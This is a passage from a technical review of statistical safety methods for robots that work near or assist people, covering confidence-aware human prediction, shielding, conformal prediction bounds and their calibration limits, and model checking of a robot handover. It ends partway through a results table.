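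In a simulation, the robot drew letters in the air close to a recorded movement of a person's arm. With the worst-case check alone, it stopped for safety 128 times on the letter M and 18 times on the letter C, and completed neither letter. With the long-term plan added, it made no safety stops on either. It never stopped on the letter S with or without the plan, which only added an unnecessary detour there. The check covered collisions between the gripper and the person's arm, not the whole robot and body. It also forbade contact, so the design helps a robot work near a person but not dress them.

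### Measuring how well the model fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, kept a predictive model of the person but had the robot estimate continually how far to trust it. The model gives each possible action *u* a probability:

P(*u*) = exp(β*Q*(*u*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*u*′))

*Q*(*u*) measures how well action *u* serves the person's presumed goal, and the sum covers all the available actions. In the researchers' example of someone walking to a known place, a step scores higher if it makes the whole route shorter. This is a model of noisily rational choice, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

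Researchers traditionally treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly but looks irrational to a robot with no information about the spill.

The robot keeps a probability for each of several values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by how likely the observed action was under that value, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

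Suppose a person can step 1 metre forward, left, right or back, and their goal is far ahead. Compared with a forward step, a sideways step lengthens the route by about 1 metre and a backward step by 2 metres, so the relative scores for forward, left, right and back are 0, −1, −1 and −2. The robot considers only β = 0 and β = 3, and gives each a probability of 50%. Under β = 0, each step has a probability of 25%. Under β = 3, the probabilities are 90.7% for forward, 4.52% for each side and 0.2% for back.

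The person first steps forward, so the probability of β = 3 becomes

0.5 × 0.907 / (0.5 × 0.907 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.784

They then step left, and it becomes

0.784 × 0.0452 / (0.784 × 0.0452 + 0.216 × 0.25) = 0.396

The robot predicts the next step by averaging over both values of β.

| | Probability of β = 3 | Next step forward | Next step left | Next step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 58% | 15% | 13% |
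| After a forward step | 78% | 77% | 9% | 6% |
| After a step to the left | 40% | 51% | 17% | 15% |

The step to the left more than doubles the predicted chance of a step back, even though the person has not stepped back. A single unexpected step therefore widens the prediction in every direction.

A long run of predictable behaviour could make the robot too slow to react. In this example, after ten forward steps, the person would have to take eight steps to the left to bring the probability of β = 3 below 50%. The software therefore gradually discounts old evidence. Bajcsy describes a version that mixes some of the starting probabilities back in before each observation. If they make up 10% of the mix, two steps to the left are enough.

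### The drone test

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small drone that had to cross a room without coming near a walking person, not on an assistive task. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone planned its route, rejecting any position with a predicted collision probability above 1%. They compared the adaptive method with robots whose β stayed at 0.05 (low confidence) or 10 (high confidence). They also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

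When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, it kept a similar distance from them under all three methods. When people walked around a spill missing from the model, the drone almost always kept a safe distance with the adaptive method, but came closer and took longer with the other two. When people turned towards a goal missing from the model, the distances were again similar, but the drone finished several seconds sooner with the adaptive method.

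The method assumes that the person ignores the robot. This held for the people in the recordings, who could not react to the simulated drone. But a person being dressed constantly reacts to the robot's pull on the sleeve, so a dressing robot would need a model in which *Q* also depends on the robot's movements.

The 1% limit holds only relative to the model, and even then only approximately. To save computing time, the planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the risk for the path is between 1% and 10%, but the planner uses 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The abstract of the journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, claims only that paths meet the chosen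 probability "to a good approximation".

Wider predictions do not always make the robot more cautious, because they spread the probability more thinly. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the drone's 3.66-metre-square test area, the chance of their being within the 0.3-metre square that counts as a collision would be 0.3² / 3.66², or about 0.7%. A 1% threshold would then let the drone fly anywhere, unless the extra margin for its own tracking errors raised that chance above the threshold. This may be one reason the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people near the spill. Bajcsy shows that the robot avoids the entire reachable set only if the threshold is zero.

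### How long a surprise goes unnoticed

A robot needs several observations to lose confidence in its model, and the person is at risk in the meantime. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how long this learning can take. They treat the robot's probabilities as a system that the person's actions control, then use optimisation to find the actions that would lead the robot to the right answer fastest and those that would delay it longest.

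In a simulated test of this method, a robot car turned left across the path of an oncoming car that might turn or go straight. The robot car first followed a plan that was safe in both cases, then committed to one prediction. When it committed after a fixed 0.33 seconds and its initial guess was wrong, the cars overlapped by an average of 1.55 metres. When it waited for the calculated worst-case learning time, an average gap of 0.54 metres remained, and it got about as close to its destination as it had with the fixed time. An assistive robot could use the same calculation to decide how long to guard against every plausible intention before it starts to help.

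Bajcsy calculated how soon a robot in a simulated bookshop could detect that a person was not following its model at all. The shortest possible detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Someone walking at 1 metre per second covers 0.9 to 2.7 metres in that time. A spasm could be over before the robot's confidence in its model fell.

Faster computers shorten only part of this delay. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) runs the method on a graphics processor, where it updates 125 times a second and can follow several people at once. But the robot still gets evidence about what a person is doing only as fast as the person moves. One of the paper's planners is also more permissive than the drone's, penalising a position only when the collision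 probability reaches 10%.

### Relying on the person to react

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the person will act to prevent an accident. Its examples come from driving. The designer specifies a backup action for the robot, such as gentle braking, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking at or above a minimum rate while steering up to 18 degrees either way. The paper assumes that the person will allow for the possibility that the robot will brake, and will take one of these backup actions whenever they cannot otherwise be sure of avoiding a collision. The rest of the time, the person may do anything.

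Before each action, the software computes every state that could result if the robot took the action and then braked, while the person used any of their backup actions. The robot goes ahead only if none of these states is a collision and both cars end at rest. Otherwise it brakes. Inala and colleagues prove that this prevents collisions with anyone who meets the assumptions, and call the property "safety modulo fault". They stress that the term does not blame the person, because the designer is responsible for choosing reasonable assumptions. By contrast, the kind of safety filter described in *SHARP* (2021) must work even if the person takes the worst possible action.

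With simulated drivers, the protected robot car was always safe and reached its goal faster than a planner designed to avoid people. Eighteen people then drove against both by keyboard. They were told to put safety first but try to get through before the robot. With these drivers, the planner designed to avoid people was "somewhat safer", so the protected car must have had some unsafe runs. If the software worked correctly, people did not always do what the proof assumed. Inala and colleagues had tuned the assumptions to be as aggressive as the simulated drivers allowed. They suggest using more cautious settings based on data from real drivers.

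The assumption is harder to justify for someone with impaired movement. Suppose a person walks towards a stationary robot at 1 metre per second. If they react at once and slow down at 1 metre per second squared, they stop within 0.5 metres. If they react half a second later and slow down at half that rate, they need 1.5 metres. A robot that relied on the 0.5-metre figure could let someone who needs 1.5 metres walk into it.

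During dressing, the protective action might be to hold still or pull the arm away. A person having a spasm cannot hold still, and someone with a weak arm may be unable to pull it out of a sleeve. Even the able-bodied participants in the trial by Hao and colleagues found it hard to lower an arm against the garment. Many people need a dressing robot because they cannot reliably make the movements such an assumption requires.

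Designers could adapt the assumption to each user. A therapist could measure how quickly the person stops or pulls away, including when tired, and the designer could base the minimum response on the slowest attempts. For someone with no reliable response, the set of backup actions would have to contain every movement they might make, which would make the method as restrictive as planning for the worst case.

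### What each assumption costs

| | Limit on speed or acceleration | Confidence in a model | Protective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot may do | Move where it can stop before any possible contact | Pass closer to people who behave as predicted | Move close if the person could still avoid a collision |
| Who bears the burden | The user, who may get help late or never | The designer, who must model likely goals, and the user while the model is wrong | The user, who must notice danger and respond |
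| When a violation becomes apparent | When sensors record a movement beyond the limit | After several unexpected movements | When the person fails to respond in an emergency |

Although every movement a person makes tests the robot's confidence in its model of them, only a near-accident tests the assumption that they will protect themselves. Months of uneventful use would therefore provide little evidence for that assumption. Engineers would have to test it deliberately, in conditions where a failure could not hurt anyone.

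A robot can also combine these assumptions. For example, a confidence-based prediction could replace the fixed estimate of expected movement in Zeestraten and colleagues' long-term plan. The worst-case check would still protect the person during the seconds it takes the robot to lose confidence in its prediction.

### When the robot has to touch the person

All these methods treat contact as a failure, so they do not suit tasks such as dressing. For such tasks, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, favours controlling the energy that passes between robot and person.

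The safety filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) combines this idea with worst-case reachable sets. It checks the movements proposed by a learned policy and has two modes. In one, the robot must be stationary wherever a collision is possible. In the other, it may keep moving if its kinetic energy is below a threshold for pain or injury. The threshold can depend on the body part, the shape of the robot part that touches it, and whether the person could be trapped. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5 joules, a 4-kilogram arm could move at up to 0.5 metres per second. A dressing robot is always within reach of the person's arm, so the threshold would apply throughout. It would have to suit the individual's body, like the impact limit in the planner by Li and colleagues.

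*ContactRL* (2025) describes a robot that learned to make deliberate contact while taking objects from a person's palm. With a safety filter active, contact forces stayed below 10 newtons in all trials. The paper suggests dressing and bathing as future uses but does not test them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces the worst-case reachable set with conformal prediction sets.

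A robot can also use its confidence in a prediction to decide whether to help. The method in *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) predicts a person's next action in everyday activities and helps only when the confidence score is high. It first calibrates the scores, so that about 90% of predictions with a score of 90% should be correct. Calibration reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy about tenfold without changing the accuracy. However, calibration describes an average over the data used to check it, so a person who moves unusually could still receive the wrong help at a high score.

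*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) comes closest to applying model confidence to touch. In it, people push a seven-joint robot arm to correct its movement. The robot estimates how well any of the objectives in its model could explain the push, and uses that estimate to decide how much to learn from the push. This prevents the robot from treating an accidental or unfamiliar push as strong evidence for whichever objective fits it best.

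A robot that loses confidence in its predictions also needs a safe fallback. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that designers specify how a robot recovers when its assumptions about a person fail. It also warns that a safety filter that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly or find no safe action left. A drone can respond to low confidence by keeping its distance, but if a robot has pulled a sleeve halfway up a person's arm, backing away could drag the arm with it.

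## A camera-guided robot arm with statistical bounds on human motion

A robot that plans for every movement a person could make has little room to work, because the reachable set grows in all directions at the person's top speed. Most real movements stay much closer to the predicted path. Conformal prediction uses recordings of people to measure how far they deviate from their predicted paths, then computes a smaller region that the person should leave no more often than a chosen rate.

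### How recordings set the bound

The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps some recordings out of the predictor's training and uses them only for calibration. Suppose a robot predicts where a person's hand will be in half a second, and engineers want a distance that the prediction error exceeds in at most a share α of new reaches. They take four steps:

1. They run the finished predictor on *n* held-out reaches and score each one by the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
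2. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. They pick the score with rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. On the next reach, the robot draws a sphere of that radius around the predicted position.

With 19 reaches and an α of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 11 centimetres, the sphere has a radius of 11 centimetres.

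The proof that this sphere contains the hand at least 90% of the time assumes that the error from the next reach and the 19 old errors are exchangeable. If no two of these 20 errors are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The sphere contains the hand exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α because *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only raise this probability.

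The argument works for any distribution of errors and any predictor, as long as the predictor was not trained on the calibration recordings. A poor predictor results in a large sphere.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected and all the cases that might come next. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the true rate varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta distribution. With 19 reaches and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in twenty gives a sphere that contains the hand less than 77% of the time.

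The average is also over people and occasions, so it does not guarantee any particular rate for an individual user. Suppose 95% of users move calmly and stay inside their spheres 94% of the time, while the other 5% have a tremor and stay inside only 14% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%, which meets the target.

### From camera images to a safety check

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, by Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), applies conformal prediction to a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. In the main tests, two cameras film the person. A neural network locates 13 joints in each image and gives each position a covariance matrix, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. Software then combines the two views into three-dimensional positions and uses the covariance matrices to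 estimate the uncertainty of those positions.

The motion predictor takes the last 50 poses (two seconds) and their uncertainties, and predicts the next 10 poses (0.4 seconds) with an uncertainty for every joint in each pose. When the robot blocks one camera's view of an elbow, the elbow's current position becomes less certain, and its predicted positions should become less certain too. Such moments are rare but critical, so the researchers gave them extra weight in training.

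The conformal score for a joint is

score = distance between predicted and actual position / σ

where σ is the predicted standard deviation in the joint's most uncertain direction. Dividing by σ lets the sphere change size from moment to moment. If the calibrated threshold were 5, a joint with a σ of 2 centimetres would get a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, and a partly hidden joint with a σ of 6 centimetres would get one of 30 centimetres. Each joint has its own threshold for each of the 10 future poses, which makes 130 thresholds. The researchers set each one so that the joint should leave its sphere in at most 0.01% of predictions.

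The spheres go to a safety filter called SARA shield. Like the short-term check by Zeestraten and colleagues, it tests each piece of planned movement together with a complete stop. If the test fails, it uses the last plan that passed. Every 4 milliseconds, it joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules, widens the capsules to allow for the thickness of the body, and checks whether the arm could touch them. Between predicted poses, the spheres grow at 2 metres per second, the upper limit on human speed that the researchers take from the safety standard ISO 13855.

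A second monitor looks for images and movements unlike the training data, for which the thresholds may be wrong. The predictor needs 50 good poses in a row, so discarding every suspicious image would disable it. If the monitor rejected 5% of images at random, 92.3% of time steps would have at least one gap in their history. The software therefore fills a gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from real images, and otherwise keeps using the old one. This prevents it from basing predictions on its own output indefinitely.

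In tests, this reduced the share of time steps with an unusable history from 16.6% to 12.6% and raised the average prediction error by only 1.9%. However, the researchers did not calibrate the thresholds on reused predictions, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to them.

### What the hourly failure rate covers

Thumm, Frei and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. They trained the motion predictor on five people, used half of a sixth person's recordings for calibration, and tested on a seventh. They compared their spheres with larger ones that allow for movement at 2 metres per second in any direction.

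To estimate how often a missed prediction would lead to a collision, the researchers replayed the test person's missed predictions at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times for each method. The arm followed a recorded pick-and-place movement.

| Method | Joint positions outside their sphere | Median sphere volume | Simulated collisions | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
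|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres per second in any direction | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 0.00000016 |
| Conformal, one shared threshold | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 0.00000095 |
| Bell-curve thresholds, no calibration | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 0.016 |

The last row shows why calibration matters. If prediction errors had followed a bell curve with the predicted spread, the thresholds in that row would have missed 0.01% of positions, but they missed 68 times as many. With calibration, the median sphere had a radius of about 28 centimetres, compared with 55 centimetres under the standard's speed assumption, so the arm could work much closer to the person. The version with one shared threshold was even safer and had a smaller median volume than the standard's spheres, but the largest 5% of its spheres exceeded 6.35 cubic metres,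 about twice the standard's figure.

The hourly limit on dangerous failures for the version with 130 thresholds is the product of three numbers. The filter makes 900,000 checks an hour. The probability that a prediction misses at least one joint is at most 1.3%. The probability that a miss leads to a collision is at most about 8 in 100 billion, which follows from the four collisions in the simulation. The resulting limit is about 0.00000095 dangerous failures an hour, or one in just over a million hours. The researchers state this limit with 99.999% confidence.

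That confidence accounts for chance in which movements and positions were sampled. Consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the researchers sensibly reduced the effective number of predictions before calculating the limit. But all the predictions came from one test person, and the 265 billion placements reused that person's 436 misses. More placements would make the simulation results more precise but add no information about other people. The actual miss rate for a joint was 0.016%, above the 0.01% target, which is unsurprising because the calibration data came from someone else.

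The test excluded every movement faster than 2 metres per second, because the standard assumes people never move that fast. A faster spasm would not count against either method. The simulated person was in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour, but an arm that helps someone eat might be near them the whole time. If the failure rate rose in proportion to time in the arm's path, an hour of continuous exposure would multiply it by 26, to about 0.000025.

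These results are not enough to certify the system. Developers of collaborative robots commonly aim for performance level d under the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Thumm and colleagues call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for that level. The standard also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and the camera system has a single channel with no backup. Processing took a median of 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres. Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work.

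The researchers also ran the system on a real arm with a depth camera. The arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not report the number of trials. It also does not report how often the arm stopped needlessly, which designers of an assistive robot would need to know. The tests used a version of the filter that forbids contact, so they do not cover tasks such as helping someone dress.

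### Why calibration has to count people

The rank argument counts cases, so its strength depends on what engineers treat as a case. Ten thousand windows from one person can all misrepresent the next user in the same way if that user moves differently.

Engineers can avoid this by recording *n* people and keeping only each person's largest error during the session. If the next user is exchangeable with those people, their largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1. A bound set at the *k*-th smallest of the recorded errors then holds for the user's whole session with a probability of at least *k*/(*n* + 1), however errors depend on one another from moment to moment. Because the bound covers the whole session, the risk doesn't build up over thousands of decisions.

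A lower guaranteed error rate requires more participants. With *n* participants, the guaranteed rate cannot go below 1/(*n* + 1), even if the bound is the largest score. A 10% rate therefore requires at least nine people, and a 0.5% rate requires 199. With too few people, the required rank does not exist. For eight people and a 10% error rate, it is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) explains that the rule then sets the bound to infinity. An infinite bound is valid but useless, because the arm could never move.

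These numbers guarantee the error rate only on average over possible calibration groups. The third column of the table gives the error rate that one group in twenty would exceed. The last column gives the number of people needed to be 95% confident that the group actually recorded meets the target. Both columns assume that the bound is the largest score.

| Target error rate | People needed on average | Error rate exceeded by 1 group in 20 | People needed for 95% confidence |
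|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 15% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 3.0% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 1.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.3% | 2,995 |

When calibration data are counted by person, the camera study's one calibration person cannot support an error rate below 50% for a new person's worst moment. This does not contradict the study's 0.01% figure, which applied to individual joint positions, but only a count of people addresses how the system would perform for its next user.

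Tourk and colleagues' ankle boots have the same problem. The nine people whose data trained the system cannot also be used for calibration. If the researchers recorded nine new people and set the threshold at the highest score any of them produced, the next wearer would still have up to a 10% chance of losing assistance at least once during familiar movement. Even if all 17 people in the study had been used only for calibration, the limit would be 1/18, or 5.6%.

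The boots' original target was to reject 0.5% of familiar windows, which is different from rejecting 0.5% of wearers. A person-level version could score each participant by the uncertainty level that 99.5% of their windows stay below. If the threshold were the highest of nine such scores, the next wearer would have a 90% chance of having at most 0.5% of their windows rejected in a session of the same length. But a threshold high enough for the most unusual walker also accepts more unfamiliar movements, so this guarantee against wrongly withholding help could cause the boots to assist wrongly more often.

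Keeping only the worst score discards most of the data. Statisticians have methods that use all of it while still distinguishing between people and recordings. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) assumes that people are exchangeable and that observations within each person are too. Its basic method guarantees the average error rate for one new observation from a new person. This guarantee is weaker than covering a whole session. A walker who tires also violates the assumption that observations within a person are exchangeable, because late steps differ from early ones. More recordings per person cannot lower the 1/(*n* + 1) limit, because the next user may still be the most unusual of the group.

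Another option is to calibrate on the actual user. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats predicting a new observation for a known person and predicting one for a new person as separate problems. For a known person, one of its methods calibrates only on that person's data, and another uses other people's data to help estimate the person's average. When a clinic has only a few recordings of a new user, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines them with data from a reference group.

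Personal calibration removes the need for data from 199 other people, but it requires enough recordings of the user, and future days must resemble the days when the recordings were made. Making these recordings may be tiring or unsafe for the people who most need help. Calibrating on other people does not avoid this difficulty, because healthy volunteers may not be exchangeable with patients.

### When the robot's plan changes how people move

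The people in Human3.6M were recorded without a robot beside them, so their movements are not exchangeable with those of someone in a closed loop with a robot. Recordings made with the robot have the same problem if its plan later changes. For example, a smaller sphere lets the arm come closer, and the person may pull back in response.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In their example, a car's plan depends on how far a pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, but that distance depends on how the car drives. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car cannot calibrate a plan in which the car accelerates.

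One response is to simulate how people would react to the new plan and calibrate on the simulation. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for a mobile robot crossing a crowd. The robot first plans a path as if its predictions were perfect. It simulates the crowd's response to that path several times and sets a safety margin based on how far its predictions differ from the simulated movements. It then replans with that margin and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the plan stops changing.

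The researchers ran 100 simulated tests with ten people in the crowd. The robot carried out 1.25 seconds of its plan at a time. With three rounds of eight simulations each, people stayed within the calculated margins for 93% of predictions, compared with 85% when the margins came from simulations of people without a robot. This supports the claim that ignoring the robot makes margins too small.

The better margins did not reduce collisions, however. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 tests with these margins, and in 99 with the margins calibrated without a robot. Both methods also exceeded the guaranteed coverage of 75%, which is low because each of the five predicted time steps may fail 5% of the time. The error rate may still be acceptable when a broken assumption removes the guarantee.

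The proven guarantee against collisions is much weaker than these results. It applies only once the process has converged, meaning that the latest plan produces the same behaviour as the previous one. The probability of avoiding everyone is then at least 1 − α*NT*, where *N* is the number of people and *T* the number of time steps. With the tested values this is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee for the same crowd would need an α of 0.001 per prediction.

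The method also depends on the simulator. Huang and colleagues used the same pedestrian model to calibrate the margins and to test the robot, although they randomly changed the goals during calibration. They suggest that using the same model is why one round worked about as well as three or ten, and they expect real people to require more. If real people hesitate or panic in ways the model leaves out, the robot calibrates on the wrong responses. The problem is harder for dressing. The simulator Hao and colleagues used could not reliably model cloth on a moving arm, so a simulator like it could not predict how someone would respond to a pull on the sleeve.

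Engineers can avoid the simulator by recalibrating on people's real responses to each successive version of the plan. Binny and Dixit analyse when this loop converges. They multiply two sensitivities: how much people's movements change when the safety margin changes, and how much the margin changes when people's movements do. If the product is below 1, the loop converges. With a product of 0.5, a margin that starts 8 centimetres from its final value is at most 4 centimetres away after one round and 2 after the next. If the product is above 1, the proof no longer applies and the margin may keep swinging.

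The condition is plausible when small changes in the margin cause small changes in the plan. It fails if a slightly larger margin makes the robot switch from approaching a person's left side to approaching their right. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the loop improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The intended guarantee covers the settled state, but people who take part in earlier rounds also need protection.

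Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin to the bound on human motion before each change of plan. Their method assumes a known limit on how strongly people respond to a change in the robot's commands. Suppose calibration with the current plan gives a radius of 0.8 metres, and the next plan could shift the person's path by at most 0.3 metres. The robot then uses 1.1 metres until it has new data. It starts from a plan with a radius already known to be safe, and reduces the radius as it gathers evidence.

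This works only if a small change in the robot's plan causes a small change in the person's movement. It gives no useful limit for someone who tolerates an approaching gripper until it is 10 centimetres away and then jerks their arm back. The paper's formula also requires at least 600 runs with the current plan to be 95% confident of a 5% error rate after an update. A car manufacturer might collect that many, but a dressing robot used twice a day would need ten months.

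### Margins that adapt while the robot works

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the margin during use. After each prediction, the software checks whether the person stayed inside the margin and updates the error rate it uses for the next one:

new rate = old rate + γ(target − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the person left the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.05, one miss lowers the rate by 4.75 percentage points, which widens the margin sharply. Each success raises the rate by 0.25 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

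Over a long enough time, the average share of misses approaches the target even if people change their behaviour. The guarantee does not limit when the misses happen. Suppose the robot makes four predictions a second and its user has 20 spasms an hour. If the margin failed for the first three predictions of every spasm, there would be 60 misses in 14,400 predictions, or about 0.4%. That is far below a 5% target, even though the margin would have failed at the start of every spasm, when the person most needed it.

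The correction also comes only after a miss, and the software needs data before it adapts well. Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive method that treated a miss for anyone in the crowd as a miss for everyone. In crowds of five people, which supplied fewer observations, coverage fell below 75% in a notable number of tests. With ten people and a new plan at every time step, coverage reached 96%, the highest figure in the study. However, the robot averaged 13.0 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 11.3 seconds for the simulation-based method.

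Long-run guarantees are more useful when the person can correct a mistake. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) describes a learned controller that turns a person's simple inputs into complex arm movements. The software calibrates on the user's data and puts an interval around each predicted action. A wide interval indicates uncertainty about what the user wants, so the gate could prompt the user or slow the arm. The coverage is again only a long-run average, so a narrow interval at a particular moment does not prove that the predicted action is right.

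### A muscle decoder that acts on its prediction sets

When the predictor chooses between a few movements instead of estimating a position, conformal prediction produces a list of possible movements. A device that can perform only one movement at a time then needs a rule for acting on the list. *MyoGestic* (Sîmpetru, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule in software that lets people with spinal cord injuries or amputations use their muscle signals to control a virtual hand, a prosthesis or a powered brace.

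A bracelet with 32 electrodes records the signals, and a classifier predicts which movement the person is attempting, such as a grasp or a bent thumb. If a set contains only one movement, MyoGestic treats it as certain and uses it. If the set contains several, MyoGestic picks the movement that appeared most often in the last 75 sets, which span about 0.7 seconds at the system's 111 predictions a second. This rule is meant to stop the hand from opening by mistake during a grasp, but it can delay an intended change.

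Five people tried to follow movements shown on a screen. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person and applied the rule to the recorded signals after the experiment.

| Participant | Accuracy of the classifier alone | Accuracy with the 75-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury, 12 years earlier | 79.4% | 88.3% |
| Spinal cord injury, 2 years earlier | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Spinal cord injury, 21 years earlier | 75.8% | 56.4% |
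| Forearm amputation, 1 year earlier | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Forearm amputation, 5 months earlier | 73.5% | 74.2% |

The rule helped three people and made control less accurate for two, including a loss of 19 points for the person with the oldest injury. A vote over time removes brief errors, but if a wrong movement keeps appearing in the sets, the vote can make the error last longer. The paper reports that all participants preferred the more stable control, but it also says the rule ran after the experiments, so it is unclear how they compared control with and without it.

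Treating a single-member prediction set as certain does not preserve the coverage guarantee. Conformal prediction limits the share of all sets that omit the true movement, but not the share of single-member sets that do. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and 400 of 1,000 sets have a single member. All 100 permitted errors could fall among those 400, so a quarter of the "certain" decisions could be wrong.

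The vote is another reason the guarantee on each set doesn't extend to the movement MyoGestic makes. If a person holds the same movement throughout the 75 sets, and each set omits it with probability at most α, then by Markov's inequality the probability that at least half the sets omit it is at most 2α. A list of all movements that appear in more than half the sets would therefore contain the right one with probability at least 1 − 2α. But MyoGestic has to choose one. If "grasp" appears in 70 sets and "bend thumb" in 72, it bends the thumb, even if the person wanted to grasp. The 1 − 2α bound also doesn't apply when someone has just changed movement, because most of the 75 sets still describe the previous one.

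Exchangeability is also doubtful for these signals. Each prediction uses about 180 milliseconds of muscle activity, most of which the previous prediction also used. The paper notes that fatigue and involuntary muscle activity change the signals. It does not state the sets' target coverage level, so readers cannot compare the observed accuracy with it.

For a valid guarantee, engineers would have to treat the classifier, the sets and the vote as one predictor and calibrate its final decision. They could record complete sessions, run the whole procedure on each, and score each session by its longest run of wrong movements. With nine held-out users, there would be a 90% probability that the next user's longest run would be no longer than the worst of theirs, if the next user resembled them and seeing the hand respond did not change how people used their muscles.

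## Handover and hospital robots checked against models of human behaviour

Conformal prediction can limit how often a predictor is wrong, but not every wrong prediction makes the task fail. Engineers can calculate the risk for a whole task by describing the robot, its sensors and the person in one mathematical model that assigns a probability to each possible step. The resulting guarantee is model-relative, meaning that it applies to the real task only as far as the model is accurate.

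### A robot that waits for three signals

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. When the person activates it, the robot picks up a part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person says they are ready too, then looks at the part and pulls gently. The robot checks three conditions:

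- **Gaze:** a motion-tracking system uses the position and direction of the person's head to judge roughly whether they are looking at the part.
- **Pressure:** changes in the robot's finger positions show whether the person is taking the weight.
- **Location:** the motion-tracking system shows whether the person's hand is on the part.

The assistance gate opens the gripper only if all three conditions hold within a time limit. Otherwise the robot keeps hold of the part and ends the handover. These checks use simple thresholds instead of a learned predictor, but the same analysis works for any sensor or predictor with known error rates.

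Webster and colleagues concentrated on one requirement, the share of handovers that succeed, and set a target of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. Two further requirements are meant to prevent the gate's errors, which are releasing the part to someone who is not ready and failing to release it to someone who is.

### Calculating a probability from a chain of states

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a model satisfies a requirement. The simplest suitable model is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

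Suppose a handover has three states: waiting, released and dropped. At each check, a waiting robot releases the part correctly with probability 0.90, drops it with probability 0.02, and keeps waiting with probability 0.08. Let *p* be the probability that a waiting robot eventually releases the part correctly. It either does so at once or waits and is back where it started, so

*p* = 0.90 + 0.08*p*

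which gives *p* = 0.90 / 0.92, or about 97.8%. If the robot has time for only two checks, the probability is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 97.2%. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for thousands of states.

Webster and colleagues used a model checker called PRISM. Their model had four modules for the person, four for the robot and its sensors, and one for time, which together produced 42,960 states. The modelled person never lost interest and always looked, pulled and placed their hand correctly. The researchers had no data on the sensors, so they assumed each was right 95% of the time.

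### Where the three methods disagreed

The researchers compared this model with a physics simulation and a trial with people, and used the disagreements to correct their models and tests.

| Step | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | 99.9995% |
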